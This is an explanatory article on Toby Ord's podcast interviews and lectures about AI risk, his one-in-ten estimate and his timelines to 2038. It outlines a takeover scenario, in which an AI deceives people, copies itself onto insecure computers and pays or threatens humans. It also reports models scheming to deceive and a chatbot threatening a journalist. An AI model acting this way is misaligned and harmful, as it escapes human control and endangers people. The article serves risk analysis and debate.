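# Toby Ord's podcast interviews and talks on AI risk

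## The recordings, and where Ord stood in 2017

Toby Ord is a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford who studies risks that could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. He first worked on the ethics of global poverty, which led him to start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. He later co-founded effective altruism, the wider movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. He spent years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and is now a senior researcher at the university's AI Governance Initiative. His book *The Precipice* came out in March 2020. According to 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, António Guterres referred to the book extensively in the plan for his second term as UN Secretary-General.

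Ord has also talked about artificial intelligence in long podcast interviews and public lectures. The recordings run from September 2017, before large language models (the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals) had reached the public, to July 2026. Unlike a single book, they show his opinions at different times. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2017, 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026, so readers can compare his answers to the same interviewer.

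### The recordings

The early recordings contain very little about AI. *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* (Wiblin, 2017) runs for about two hours, nearly all of it on ethics and history. Ord also spoke at EA Global, the main effective altruism conference, in 2018 and 2019. He gave one substantial answer about AI in the *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, and at the 2019 London event he mentioned it only in the questions after his lecture.

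After *The Precipice* came out, Ord gave several interviews about the whole book. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* has a ten-minute chapter on AI, about half the length of the one on climate change. Grimes's *Toby Ord* (2020), the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, Clearer Thinking, and Rationally Speaking's *Humanity on the precipice* (2021) covered similar topics. In 2024 Ord returned to the book's risks in a lecture, *The Precipice Revisited*. From 2025 his interviews are almost entirely about AI. They include 80,000 Hours' fourth episode with him, Forethought's *Inference Scaling, AI Agents, and Moratoria*, and the Within Reason podcast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*. The others are his interview on The Trajectory, a series about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks),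 and 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*.

| Date | Recording | Share that concerns AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2017 | Wiblin, 80,000 Hours no. 6 | One answer and some passing remarks in about 2 hours |
| 2018 | EA Global, London, fireside chat (transcript posted) | One answer and an estimate |
| 2019 | Ord, EA Global London lecture (transcript posted) | None in the lecture, two mentions in the questions |
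| 7 March 2020 | 80,000 Hours no. 72 | About 10 minutes of 3 h 14 min |
| 21 March 2020 | Grimes, EA Global Q&A (transcript posted) | One mention, in a list of risks |
| April 2020 | Future of Life Institute | One risk among several |
| 23 June 2020 | Sam Harris, Making Sense no. 208 | Apparently slight (see below) |
| Undated, after the book | Clearer Thinking no. 59 | Not among the announced topics |
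| 10 December 2021 | Rationally Speaking no. 262 | One of three risks in the description |
| 2023 | 80,000 Hours | Main subject is the perils of maximising good |
| 2024 | Ord, EA Global Bay Area lecture | One of four risks |
| 2025 | 80,000 Hours | Throughout |
| 2025 | Forethought, ForeCast podcast | Throughout |
| 2025 | The Trajectory | AGI is the subject of the series |
| Undated, after the book | *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Within Reason no. 131 | Nearly throughout |
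| 2 July 2026 | 80,000 Hours, fifth appearance | Throughout, 2 h 46 min |

The Harris conversation's coverage of AI is the hardest to judge. Harris (2020), in *Existential Risk*, lists asteroid impacts, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and a good deal of moral philosophy among the topics, but not AI. In Summify's machine-made summary, *Existential Risk*, Ord names advanced AI alongside nuclear war and engineered pathogens as a human-made danger, with no argument or probability specific to AI. This is weak evidence, but both descriptions fit a conversation in which Ord mentioned AI and said little more about it.

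How long Ord spent on a risk in an interview is a poor guide to how worried he was about it. In a 2018 interview for EA Global, he told his interviewer, the philosopher Will MacAskill, that AI was "probably the biggest risk", but in his 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours he spent twice as long on climate change as on AI.

### Longtermism, lock-in and existential risk

Ord spent most of the 2017 interview arguing why the far future matters, and what he later says about AI depends on that argument. He used the word longtermism for the view that people matter equally, whenever they live. He thought most people would agree with this view if they heard it stated plainly, but that few had thought about what follows from it.

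What follows depends on Ord's claim that someone alive today may be able to do more for people a million years from now than for their own contemporaries. His reason was that some outcomes lock in. People in the distant future would usually be best placed to help themselves, because they would have better technology, but they could not undo these outcomes. Extinction is the clearest case, because it leaves no one to invent a remedy. A global dictatorship could also lock in, if it were so stable that the people under it could never break out. Ord used Orwell's *1984* as his example, and thought North Korea less secure because it still faces threats from outside. He also described a case that looks more benign, in which a civilisation settles too early on an ethical system that misses most of what is valuable and then enthusiastically teaches it to its children.

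An existential risk, in this usage, is a risk of any such permanent loss of almost all the future's potential value. Ord complained to MacAskill in 2018 that even effective altruists often took the term to mean only extinction. He also said that humanity can't learn to handle these events by trial and error, because it must avoid every one of them.

Ord also gave reasons besides the welfare of future people. Someone who cares about art and science can consider that most of humanity's achievements may lie ahead. Someone more conservative can follow Edmund Burke, who saw society as a partnership across generations, and ask what it would mean to be the generation that ended it. Ord also talked about virtues of a whole civilisation, such as prudence. He said that staking a possible billion years for the sake of one century is like a person staking their whole life on what happens this minute.

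Wiblin raised the standard philosophical objection, the person-affecting view. On this view, ethics is about making people happy and gives us no reason to create happy people, so the billions who would never be born lose nothing. Ord answered by comparing three options: add nobody to the world, add a person with a modestly good life, or add that same person with a better life. The third option is better than the second. But if adding a happy person is neutral, both are exactly as good as adding nobody, and therefore as good as each other, which is a contradiction. The argument assumes that "neutral" means "equally good". A philosopher can avoid the contradiction by saying that the options can't be ranked against each other, and Ord acknowledged such attempts. He objected that they break ordinary principles of rational choice, and said that after fifty years he knew of no philosopher who used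 a version someone else had worked out.

Ord accepted that a pound matters less to people who will be richer, and that one should discount the future by the chance that humanity won't be there to enjoy it. He rejected any further discount just because something happens later. Wiblin added that, at one per cent a year, such a discount would make Tutankhamun's welfare outweigh that of everyone now alive.

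Ord was less sure whether preventing extinction is the best way to improve the long-term future, and called this an open question. He credited the philosopher Nick Beckstead with noticing that the same reasoning applies to everything else people do. Saving one life also has effects that last for centuries, and making civilisation one per cent better for all time might be a serious rival to preventing extinction.

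### Why this century

The historical half of Ord's argument is that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom and ability to coordinate. Farming, science and industry each made humanity more powerful, and in the 1940s nuclear weapons made people capable of destroying themselves. To show that this gap made a real difference to the danger, Ord first had to show that the danger from nature was small.

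*Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the chance of natural extinction in any one century were *r*, the probability of surviving this long would be (1 − *r*) to the power of 2,000. With *r* at one in 2,000, that is about 37 per cent, so our survival would be unsurprising. With *r* at one in 200, it is about one in 23,000, so our survival would need explaining. Ord said a paper of his had narrowed the estimated average time between natural extinctions to somewhere from 200,000 to 100 million years. By his 2019 lecture he was using the fossil record to cap the natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century. The fossil record also helps answer the objection that only survivors can make this calculation, because it includes many species that died out.

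None of this bears on dangers that did not exist for most of those 2,000 centuries, and the evidence about them is thinner. Ord thought the near-misses of the Cold War implied a real chance of all-out nuclear war, perhaps one in three, but he granted that recent work on nuclear winter suggested such a war was unlikely to kill everyone. So the one man-made danger with a track record probably wouldn't cause extinction, and the case has to rest on future technologies. Ord more or less said so, arguing that the process that produced the bomb will sooner or later produce something worse unless radical invention is about to end. He put the total risk for this century at about one in six, "like Russian roulette".

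Ord argued that reducing the risk to humanity is about as valuable even if humanity is nearly indestructible. If the risk is only one in a million per century, humanity can expect about a million more centuries, so there is less risk to remove but far more future to protect, and the two roughly cancel out. In the simplest model, with a constant risk *r* per century, the expected future is about 1/*r* centuries, so removing this century's risk gains *r* × 1/*r*, or one century's worth of value, whatever *r* is.

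But one century is much less than the billion years Ord had been talking about. The stakes are that large only if the risk later falls and stays low. Ord expected this. He hoped humanity could reach "a safe position" this century and move slowly after that, and he said that more realistic models make the future count for more. So the enormous value he placed on surviving the present depends on optimism about what comes after it.

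### What Ord said about AI in 2017

AI comes up about half a dozen times. It first appears, without comment, in a list of new dangers: "synthetic biology, artificial intelligence, maybe nanotechnology". Later it is an example of a technology one could work on directly, rather than improving education or civilisation's general good sense and hoping that helps.

Ord came closest to proposing a policy when he remarked that humanity could develop both AI and synthetic biology without much risk if it took things "slow and steady" and worked on safety and policy as well as speed. He expected the two technologies to be the atomic energy of their century, with large benefits and large threats. He was encouraged that, unlike atomic energy, neither was classified, so Wiblin's listeners could work on them. He wanted more people with science training in government and more people with a grasp of ethics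 in the scientific societies, as well as researchers on technical safety.

Near the end, Wiblin asked Ord to rank the specific risks that worried him most, and Ord put AI first. He called it very likely the most powerful technology of the century and said it "keeps me awake at night", though he expected humanity to manage it. He ranked synthetic biology slightly lower. He referred listeners to *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by his Oxford colleague Nick Bostrom, for the reasons AI might be dangerous.

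He did give one argument for the ranking. He said that in most periods of history people could not have named the largest risks ahead of them, and that this was probably still true. But he argued that if humanity learned to manage such risks this century, most of the dangers nobody had thought of yet would arrive afterwards, when it was better prepared, while AI and synthetic biology would arrive before then.

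AI was already at the top of Ord's list in 2017, but he gave almost none of the case for putting it there in the interview. He did not explain how an AI system might come to threaten humanity, and he gave no date and no probability for AI on its own. Wiblin didn't ask for any of these, and his next question was about colonising Mars. Ord told MacAskill a year later that the probability was roughly one in ten, and in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) his median date for AI able to take over the world is 2038.

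### How far to trust the recordings

Ord was a trustee of 80,000 Hours when Wiblin first interviewed him. Wiblin disclosed this at the start, joking that any sycophancy was sincere, and said partway through that he was "in pretty strong agreement". Most of the other hosts were friendly too. MacAskill is a fellow founder of effective altruism, and the Future of Life Institute's Lucas Perry opened by recommending the book to "all persons of our day and age". Wiblin does press Ord in later years, but in 2017 neither of them doubted that advanced AI was dangerous, so Ord never had to defend the premise.

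Ord's later recollections deserve less weight than what he said at the time. In the 2026 interview he recalled thinking, about fifteen years earlier, that there should perhaps be a moratorium on AI systems that improve themselves. He said the idea was then too far outside respectable discussion to pursue. He may well be remembering correctly, but the 2017 interview contains no such proposal, only the remark about going slow and steady.

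Ord gives his numbers more tentatively in speech than they appear in print. In 2017 he compared the risk from synthetic biology, "maybe" one per cent, with the extra risk from a war between great powers, then said he had made the figures up to illustrate the point. He told MacAskill in 2018 that his estimates were "all very rough", and while going through them he wondered aloud whether he should move more of the total to risks nobody has thought of. He gave numbers anyway because, he said, if one person calls a risk tiny and another calls it really important, both may be thinking of one per cent.

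## How likely Ord thinks an AI catastrophe is

In March 2020 Ord told 80,000 Hours that unaligned AI had about a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential within a hundred years. Unaligned AI is AI that acts on goals that differ from what people want. He had given MacAskill roughly the same figure two years earlier, but this time Wiblin asked him why it was so high.

### Where one in ten comes from

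Ord split the estimate into two parts. He said there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity in the next hundred years, and about a 20% chance that, if they did, they would lose control of their future. Multiplying the two gives 10%.

Ord based his estimate of a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI this century partly on his own knowledge (his first degree was in computer science) and partly on surveys. He said the typical AI expert put the chance at about 50%, and so did the public. He thought anyone with a wildly different number should explain why. The public's agreement adds little evidence, since few people outside the field know anything about AI that the experts don't.

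He had less evidence for the 20%. He relied on the views of people working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, who found it extremely difficult and were "not that hopeful about it". They know the problem best, so their pessimism is some evidence of danger. But people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to take up alignment research, so some of the pessimism probably came before the research. Ord also asked why anyone would put the chance of a good outcome much above 80% when humanity would be handing over to cleverer entities. Wiblin agreed that 95% would be a strong claim about a technology that nobody had yet built or understood.

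The table shows how the total changes with each answer. Ord's own answers are in the middle.

| Chance that AI surpasses humanity this century | 5% chance of then losing control | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | **10%** | 25% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 18% | 45% |

Ord's estimate depends more on the thinly supported number, the chance that smarter-than-human AI would be fatal if it arrived. Someone who is certain it would be fatal, but otherwise agrees with Ord, multiplies his estimate by five, while someone who is certain only that it will arrive this century doubles it. Using Wiblin's 95% chance of success instead lowers the estimate to 2.5%.

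Ord did not think such a person was being unreasonable. He said his number was "just not all that different, really, from 2%". With so little evidence and so much judgement involved, it doesn't take much to shift someone's estimate by a factor of five, and he thought that people at 2% and at 10% should do much the same things. That seems right for deciding whether to take AI risk seriously, since 2% is still twenty times the risk he assigned to nuclear war. It is less obviously right for deciding how much to give up to avoid that risk. A person could reasonably support a ban on advanced AI at 10% but oppose it at 2% because of the benefits that would be lost.

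AI accounts for roughly three-fifths of the total risk Ord estimated, which is about 17%, or one in six. He gave engineered pandemics one in 30, unforeseen human-made dangers another one in 30, and nuclear war and climate change one in 1,000 each. Natural risks add very little.

In estimating one in six, Ord assumed that people will respond to the danger. If the world carried on mostly ignoring these risks, he guessed the chance for the century would be one in three. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove. He expected people to respond because there would be warnings as AI and engineered pandemics matured, including near misses that people could not ignore. He did not say how much of the one in three came from AI. If AI made up the same share of it as of the one in six, the risk from AI would be about one in five.

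Ord called all these figures subjective. He did not expect readers of *The Precipice* to feel compelled to accept them.

### How AI could take control

The argument behind the estimate goes roughly as follows.

1. People, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, decide what happens to life on Earth because of their cognitive abilities. Ord included communication, learning and teamwork across generations as well as individual intelligence.
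2. People may build something that surpasses them in these abilities.
3. If it is an agent, meaning a system that chooses its actions in order to bring about a goal, it would have reasons to deceive people and take control from them, because control helps with almost any goal.
4. It could get that control without a body.
5. If it did, the future would serve its goal, and humanity would lose most of what it could have achieved.

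The comparison with other animals shows that superior abilities can bring control, but not that they must. One large difference is that orangutans did not design people, while AI developers choose what they build and can test it first. Ord's estimate of an 80% chance of coming through the transition allows for a good chance that this will work.

Ord spent the most time on how a computer program could gain power in the physical world, because he found that people pictured robots and got stuck. Hitler and Stalin each began as one person and gained control of a large fraction of the world's military power by influencing other people. An AI system could copy itself onto millions of poorly secured computers and then pay, threaten or entice people to act for it. In the book, Ord imagines it building a criminal underworld until it is as powerful as a nation state and almost impossible to remove.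 He chose steps that humans have already managed, so the scenario doesn't require superhuman abilities. Wiblin added that a disease is unlikely to reach the last 1% of people, in remote places and submarines, whereas an AI system could be trying to reach them.

Ord said it was unclear whether even an AI that had gone badly wrong would want to kill everyone, since people might be the most interesting thing it had access to. It might keep them around as evidence that helped it pursue its goal. That would still be an existential catastrophe, because people would no longer have any say in their future. Ord also dates a catastrophe from the moment it becomes irreversible, so by his definition this one could happen well before anybody died, or without anybody dying.

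He also did not think that the end of *Homo sapiens* would have to be a catastrophe. He told the Future of Life Institute a few weeks later that people might create digital beings to replace them, and that these could count as humanity's "rightful heirs" if they could fulfil its potential. So he fears AI taking over and making the future bad or drastically smaller. This makes the 20% estimate harder to judge, because it depends on what counts as a good future as well as on who controls that future.

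### Objections and replies

Arden Koehler, a researcher at 80,000 Hours who was interviewing Ord alongside Wiblin, pointed out that everyone would want to avoid this catastrophe and that only people's own actions could cause it, so a 20% chance sounds surprisingly high. Ord partly agreed. If AI were certain to destroy humanity, and everyone could see it, he would hope nobody would finish building it.

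But nuclear weapons made him doubt that this protection was reliable, because some planners counted mutual destruction as a reason to renew their arsenals. He also expected the arguments about AI to stay uncertain, so a sensible person might put the danger at 20% while others said 2% or 50%. The developers who go ahead will then tend to be the ones who said 2%. With enough developers, the most optimistic one effectively decides, even if the average opinion is accurate. Economic and military pressure makes this worse. He told the Future of Life Institute that if one country held off, others might run ahead and create a similar amount of risk.

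Koehler then asked whether someone so uncertain should start from a conservative estimate, such as that humanity probably won't die out because it hasn't yet, and move away from it only when the evidence is strong. Ord saw this as a habit from science, where the person with the radical hypothesis has to prove it. He thought the habit helped with social problems in science, such as too many false positives or biased researchers, but didn't show what a person should believe. "You should take a realistic stance on everything," he said. He described his own approach as ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. If the typical AI researcher thinks there is an even chance of building something that outthinks humanity, he saw no reason to start out nearly certain that people would still be in charge afterwards. He would start somewhere between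 5% and 95%.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats "unproven" as "close to zero". It doesn't justify 20% specifically, and Ord accepted that with so little evidence people would not all reach the same estimate. He also left room for a sceptical reply, since one might worry about biased researchers and false positives in a small field whose members mostly joined because they were already alarmed.

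MacAskill had a more precise version of the sceptical argument, and had told Wiblin that the risk of existential catastrophe this century was below 1%. As Ord summarised the argument, humanity might last a million centuries, so before looking at any evidence, the chance that this century is the most important is one in a million. Vague evidence about one's own time can't raise that chance very far. Ord objected to spreading the probability evenly. If humanity dies out in one century, no later century can be the decisive one, so earlier centuries should get more of the probability. He added that starting from one in a million would almost rule out extinction this century before anyone had examined any of the dangers.

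Ord's alternative was Laplace's rule of succession, which applies to an event with a constant but unknown chance of happening. If the event has not happened in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next *m* is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Ord preferred to count people as the trials. About 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so he would set *n* at 95 and *m* at 5, which gives about one in 20. But if the trials are centuries, with 2,000 in the past and the present one next, the rule gives about one in 2,000. So Ord had a good case against one in a million but a much weaker case for one in 20. Both figures are starting points for judging whether this century is the most important, not estimates of the risk from AI.

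Ord had also said that uncertainty tends to make a risk worse, because the worst outcomes remain possible. Koehler replied that in that case people should worry most about things they haven't thought of, and Wiblin said that the argument "proves too much", since everyone would have to work on whatever they knew least about. Ord agreed that ignorance was not enough, and said he would be much less concerned about AI without the comparison with human intelligence and the arguments about agents seeking control. Consistent with this, he put the risk from unforeseen dangers at only a third of the risk from AI, though he admitted that he had trouble defending why his figure for unforeseen dangers wasn't higher.

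Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, criticised those arguments about agents in a podcast interview later in 2020. He said the classic versions assume AI will jump suddenly from modest abilities to overwhelming ones, leaving no time to notice and correct bad goals. They also tend to assume developers will first make a system brilliant and then try to give it the right goals, when in practice training shapes both together. Garfinkel put the risk from AI over the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. If he shared Ord's 50% for the first question, that would imply a 0.2% to 2% chance of losing control, at least ten times lower than Ord's estimate. Even so, he thought the risk was more than high enough to justify a lot of work.

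### From game-playing agents to language models

Ord said in 2020 that he would worry much less if advanced AI turned out to be a system that just answered questions, and nobody could or would turn it into an agent. Such a system would not be "remotely like a species", so the comparison with humans and orangutans would no longer apply. Wiblin asked whether it might want to get better at answering. Ord replied that this depended on how it chose its answers. If it picked whichever answer would earn the best rating for accuracy, it would still be an agent whose only actions were answers, and it would keep many of an agent's dangers. Ideally, it would give an answer because the answer was true, without regard to what would happen next.

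When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the leading AI systems were AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. These game-playing programs learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. They learned to push towards victory however their opponents resisted. By the time of his lecture in February 2024, the leading systems were language models, which are not agents by nature. Ord said that the classic threat scenario of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI risk, therefore "doesn't directly apply". He had used that scenario in the book, and he called the change "a big deal".

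Ord recognized that people would be able to make powerful agents out of language models, but he hoped they would not have to. Companies might first build a safe AI that wasn't an agent and use it to help make agents safe, or governments might outlaw advanced agents and keep the benefits of other AI. When Ord posted the lecture online, one reader replied that the industry was already trying to build agents, citing Anthropic's Claude, which had learned to operate a computer.

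According to the summary of *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, from November 2025, Ord explained that language models began as non-agents, but that reinforcement learning had led them to pursue goals and sometimes scheme to deceive people. His 2020 answer to Wiblin would lead one to expect this. A model that has only learned to predict text does not choose its words for their effects, but reinforcement learning then rewards it for outputs that lead to good results, which brings back the kind of choice he was worried about.

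A second change, which has lasted better, is that language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, which includes information about human values. The game-playing systems had no such information, and Ord said in his 2024 lecture that it had been very unclear how anyone could ever teach them human values. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that on almost every page of every book some human is judging another, "whether it's Lizzy Bennet judging Mr Darcy, or what have you". He credited the computer scientist Stuart Russell with predicting this.

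AI systems can learn what people value without caring about it, and in 2024 Ord described the remaining problem as "making them care". A model that deceives its users may be able to predict that they would object. Training AI on novels helps reduce the danger that it will misunderstand what people want, but does much less to reduce the danger that it will pursue something else.

The third change is in how people expect AI to improve. In Yudkowsky's older picture, a program that could not yet read English would start rewriting its own code and become vastly more intelligent before anyone could step in, so its makers would have to get its values exactly right beforehand. By 2026 Ord thought progress was turning out to be much more gradual, with people and AI systems working together, and he told 80,000 Hours that this looked "somewhat safer". He compared it to planting an unfamiliar tree. A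 gardener who can check the leaves every day and adjust the watering has a much better chance than one who has to build a watering machine, switch it on and hope. Garfinkel had made a similar point about gradual progress six years earlier. Ord still saw serious dangers in AI systems that help build their successors.

In 2024 he had also suggested that language models might level off near human ability, because they learn from text written by people. Another reader of Ord's lecture doubted that the evidence supported this, and the idea has not held up in mathematics, at least. By the time of the 2026 interview, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that several mathematicians had tried to settle.

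By 2024, the once rather academic AI labs had come to depend on very large corporations because language models need so much computing power. Ord worried that these corporations understood the risks less well than the labs did and would push them into hasty releases. Microsoft's search chatbot had already threatened a journalist who had written about it. Ord thought the chatbot was acting out a character and did not really want revenge, but Microsoft had still released it in that state. Governments, however, had begun to take the danger seriously, and 28 countries and the EU had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Ord called the effect of language models on the risk "quite mixed", since he thought the racing was bad but welcomed the new interest from governments.

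### Whether the number has changed

Ord raised the question of his new numbers at the end of the 2024 lecture but didn't give any. His old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he said that none of them had "moved that far". With that rounding, one in ten stands for anything from about 3% to about 30%, so his estimate could have doubled or halved without changing the published figure.

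Ord does not seem to have replaced his one in ten estimate in any other recording. The published descriptions of his conversations with Rationally Speaking (2021) and Harris include no new figure. In 2026 he mentioned a one in 100 chance that AI causes human extinction, but only as an illustration. He told 80,000 Hours that even someone 99% sure of safety is accepting 80 million deaths on average, more than in the Second World War. Extinction is also narrower than the loss of control that his one in ten estimate covers.

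His forecasts suggest that one of the two original numbers has gone up. According to a rough range he gave 80,000 Hours in 2026, he thought there was a 90% chance that AI able to take over the world would arrive within about a hundred years. In 2020 he had given a 50% chance to a similar but not identical event, AI becoming more intelligent than humanity. If he still thought there was a 20% chance of then losing control, his total would now be about 18%. The total would have stayed at 10% only if he had lowered that 20% to about 11%.

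## When Ord expects transformative AI

In July 2026 Ord told 80,000 Hours that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to, and that make science and technology advance at least twice as fast. He put the chance of it arriving within five years at about 20%. His 80% interval ran from roughly three years to 100, with a 10% chance on either side.

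### How his dates have moved

| Date | Event | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | AI more intelligent than humanity | About 50% within 100 years |
| 2025 | AGI, as AI companies strictly define it | "Maybe a quarter" by 2030 |
| July 2026 | Transformative AI | 10% within about 3 years, 20% within 5, 50% by 2038, 90% within about 100 |

The events in the 2020 and 2026 forecasts could happen years apart. AI could surpass people before there are enough chips to run many copies of it, in which case it might not speed up science much. AI could also become able to take over without being better than people at everything.

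Even so, Ord clearly expects transformative AI earlier than he did in 2020. His 2020 estimate of a 50% chance within a century puts his median at about 2120, some 80 years after his current one. His view could have stayed the same only if he had believed in 2020 that AI able to take over the world would arrive about 80 years before AI more intelligent than humanity, which is implausible. Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. Ord cited the policy researcher Helen Toner for the finding that estimates on some forecasting platforms had fallen from about 50 years to five.

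It is harder to tell whether Ord changed his forecast between 2025 and 2026. A 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 20% chance of transformative AI by mid-2031 are compatible with no change, because transformative AI is the more demanding target. Ord prefers that target because people can no longer agree on whether AGI has arrived. He wouldn't call a system AGI if it couldn't run a café profitably, but he admitted that he couldn't prove that someone who did was wrong.

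Ord's 2026 figures put half the probability in the 12 years before 2038 and another 40 percentage points in the 88 years after that, so the chance per year falls from about four points to less than half a point. The tail is long partly because Ord thinks there is at least a 10% chance that people decide not to build such systems, perhaps through a treaty, and that this alone keeps them from existing by 2040. He forecasts when transformative AI will exist, and complains that many people instead forecast when companies could build it if nothing got in the way, which is a kind of forecast nobody can ever show to be wrong.

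### What more computing power buys

In 2025 Ord told 80,000 Hours that the range of dates he found credible for transformative AI had widened. A year earlier he had thought that anyone could extend the curves of AI progress to get a decent idea of what would happen when. Those curves came from pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text.

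Researchers measure a language model by how badly it predicts text it has not seen. This error falls smoothly as they use more computing power, or compute, a pattern they call a scaling law. Ord calculated that halving the error takes about a million times as much compute. If error is proportional to compute raised to the power −*a*, then a million to the power −*a* must equal one half, which makes *a* about 0.05.

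| Increase in compute | Share of error removed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 |
| 70 times | 19% | GPT-2 to GPT-3, or GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
| 10,000 times | 37% | Wiblin's cautious guess at growth by 2040 |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | |

Ord called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship". He said most academics would have seen that they needed a larger experiment than any computer science department had ever run, and looked for another method. The companies realised that they could afford it. The models improved far more than the error did: GPT-3 felt "worlds away" from GPT-2, although the law implies that its error was only about a fifth lower. Ord named this contrast the scaling paradox. It makes the law less useful for predicting when transformative AI will arrive, because nobody knows how low a transformative system's error would be.

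Then OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with ten times the compute of GPT-4, and the press reported that the results had disappointed the company. Ord took this as a sign that pre-training had started to yield smaller gains, though he noted that not everyone agreed. Some of the disappointment was to be expected anyway, because the scaling law predicts only a little over half as much improvement from a tenfold increase as from the earlier 70-fold ones.

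The companies turned to inference, the computing a finished model does each time someone uses it. Ord compared pre-training to paying for an employee's education, which a company does once, and inference to giving that employee longer to do each job, which it pays for every time. If transformative abilities would take 10,000 times the pre-training of GPT-4, and a company got them through longer thinking instead, a system that might have cost a dollar an hour to run would cost $10,000 an hour. The abilities would exist, but hardly anyone would use them until the price fell. Wiblin thought it might fall by a little less than a factor of ten each year. Ord replied that the reductions would stop at some point, but that nobody knew where that point was.

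His example was an early version of OpenAI's o3, which solved about 80% of a set of visual puzzles, compared with about 20% for its predecessor, o1, but used roughly a thousand times the compute. For a single puzzle, o3 made 1,024 separate attempts, each as long as a 50-page paper, and gave the most common answer. Ord reckoned that this was as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and cost tens of thousands of dollars, for a puzzle his ten-year-old could solve in a couple of minutes. OpenAI's chart made the progress look steady because each mark along the bottom stood for ten times the resources of the one before. The results were consistent with o3 being no more efficient than o1. The version OpenAI eventually released scored about 50% when testers tried it.

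Still, Ord thought the experiment was a useful look at what might be affordable a year or more later. A company's progress has not stalled if it can get such a preview by spending more.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, used Ord's analyses to explain why many forecasters had pushed their dates back. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from longer thinking, and the world didn't have enough chips to repeat that increase. Reinforcement learning also looked inefficient, because a model may reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its final answer was right. Ord estimated that this might use compute a million times less efficiently than pre-training. But Wiblin wasn't sure the pessimists were right, because whenever one kind of scaling had slowed, the companies had found another.

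Ord had described one candidate himself, the procedure by which DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go. The system used far more compute to search for good moves than it could in normal play, then trained itself to pick those moves without searching. Its improved intuition made the next search better, and after more than a thousand rounds it played far better than any human. Ord gave perhaps a 10% chance that the same procedure would work for reasoning models, and thought there was a substantial chance that something like it would. His range spread in both directions because progress could be explosive if such a method worked, and transformative AI could take much longer than people expected if every such method failed.

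### The case for broad timelines

By 2026 Ord was arguing that people should stop describing their timelines as short or long and admit that they are broad. His best summary of when AI will arrive was "We don't know".

Even a perfect extrapolation of AI progress charts would not give a date for transformative AI, because no point on them clearly marks human-level ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest task that an AI agent can complete half the time, counted in the hours a person would need. This length has grown exponentially. Some people expected agents to match human workers once it reached eight hours, then 40, but Ord saw no reason why any particular number should mark human level. The measure also leaves out cost. According to Wiblin, the cost of running agents had grown at a similar rate to task length, and some agents cost about as much per hour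 as a human software engineer.

Benchmarks have the same problem. Image-recognition systems mastered handwritten digits, then photographs of objects, then harder photographs. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, reasoning models went from a few per cent to nearly full marks on a hard American school mathematics competition. Ord used to feel there couldn't be many more tests to pass, but he now wonders whether there might be ten more. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, whereas learning to run a café in the same way would mean running 100,000 unprofitable cafés first.

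Ord also pointed to lasting disagreement among experts. AI researchers know the technology, but economists know more about earlier waves of automation, and psychologists also have relevant knowledge. When two experts disagree, each should expect the other to have the more accurate view about half the time, so a narrow forecast means dismissing many well-informed people. This is a strong argument against certainty, but it is weaker if some experts have evidence that others lack, as AI company employees do about unreleased models.

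Even the most bullish forecasters give wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had a median of four years when Ord spoke, but his 80% interval ran from nine months to 14 years. The later date is about 19 times as far away as the earlier one, compared with about 33 times for Ord's own interval. Ord also cited a survey led by Katja Grace of more than 2,000 machine-learning researchers, in which the interval ran from four years to more than a century.

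Wiblin was nervous about relying on these ranges because Kokotajlo's group had spent much more time modelling fast scenarios than slow ones, so the late dates might be an afterthought. Some of them might also reflect the possibility of a war that destroyed civilisation. Ord doubted that war accounted for much, but he didn't address whether the late dates were an afterthought. That concern is fair, because dates that a forecaster has hardly considered are poor evidence that AI could take that long.

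Wiblin could easily imagine transformative AI taking until 2035 but found 2045 hard to believe, given that the industry might have 10,000 times as much compute by 2040. Ord was not astonished by the idea of 2045. Compute has grown quickly partly because investors kept spending more and because TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, gave AI a growing share of its production. That share can't go above 100%, and nobody can quickly build ten more TSMCs, so he expects growth to slow around 2030. Models have already been trained on nearly all existing books and scientific papers. If scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by 2030 or 2035, he would suspect that it needs new ideas, which arrive unpredictably. Yet by the scaling law, 10,000 times the compute would roughly match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and few people foresaw what that jump would bring.

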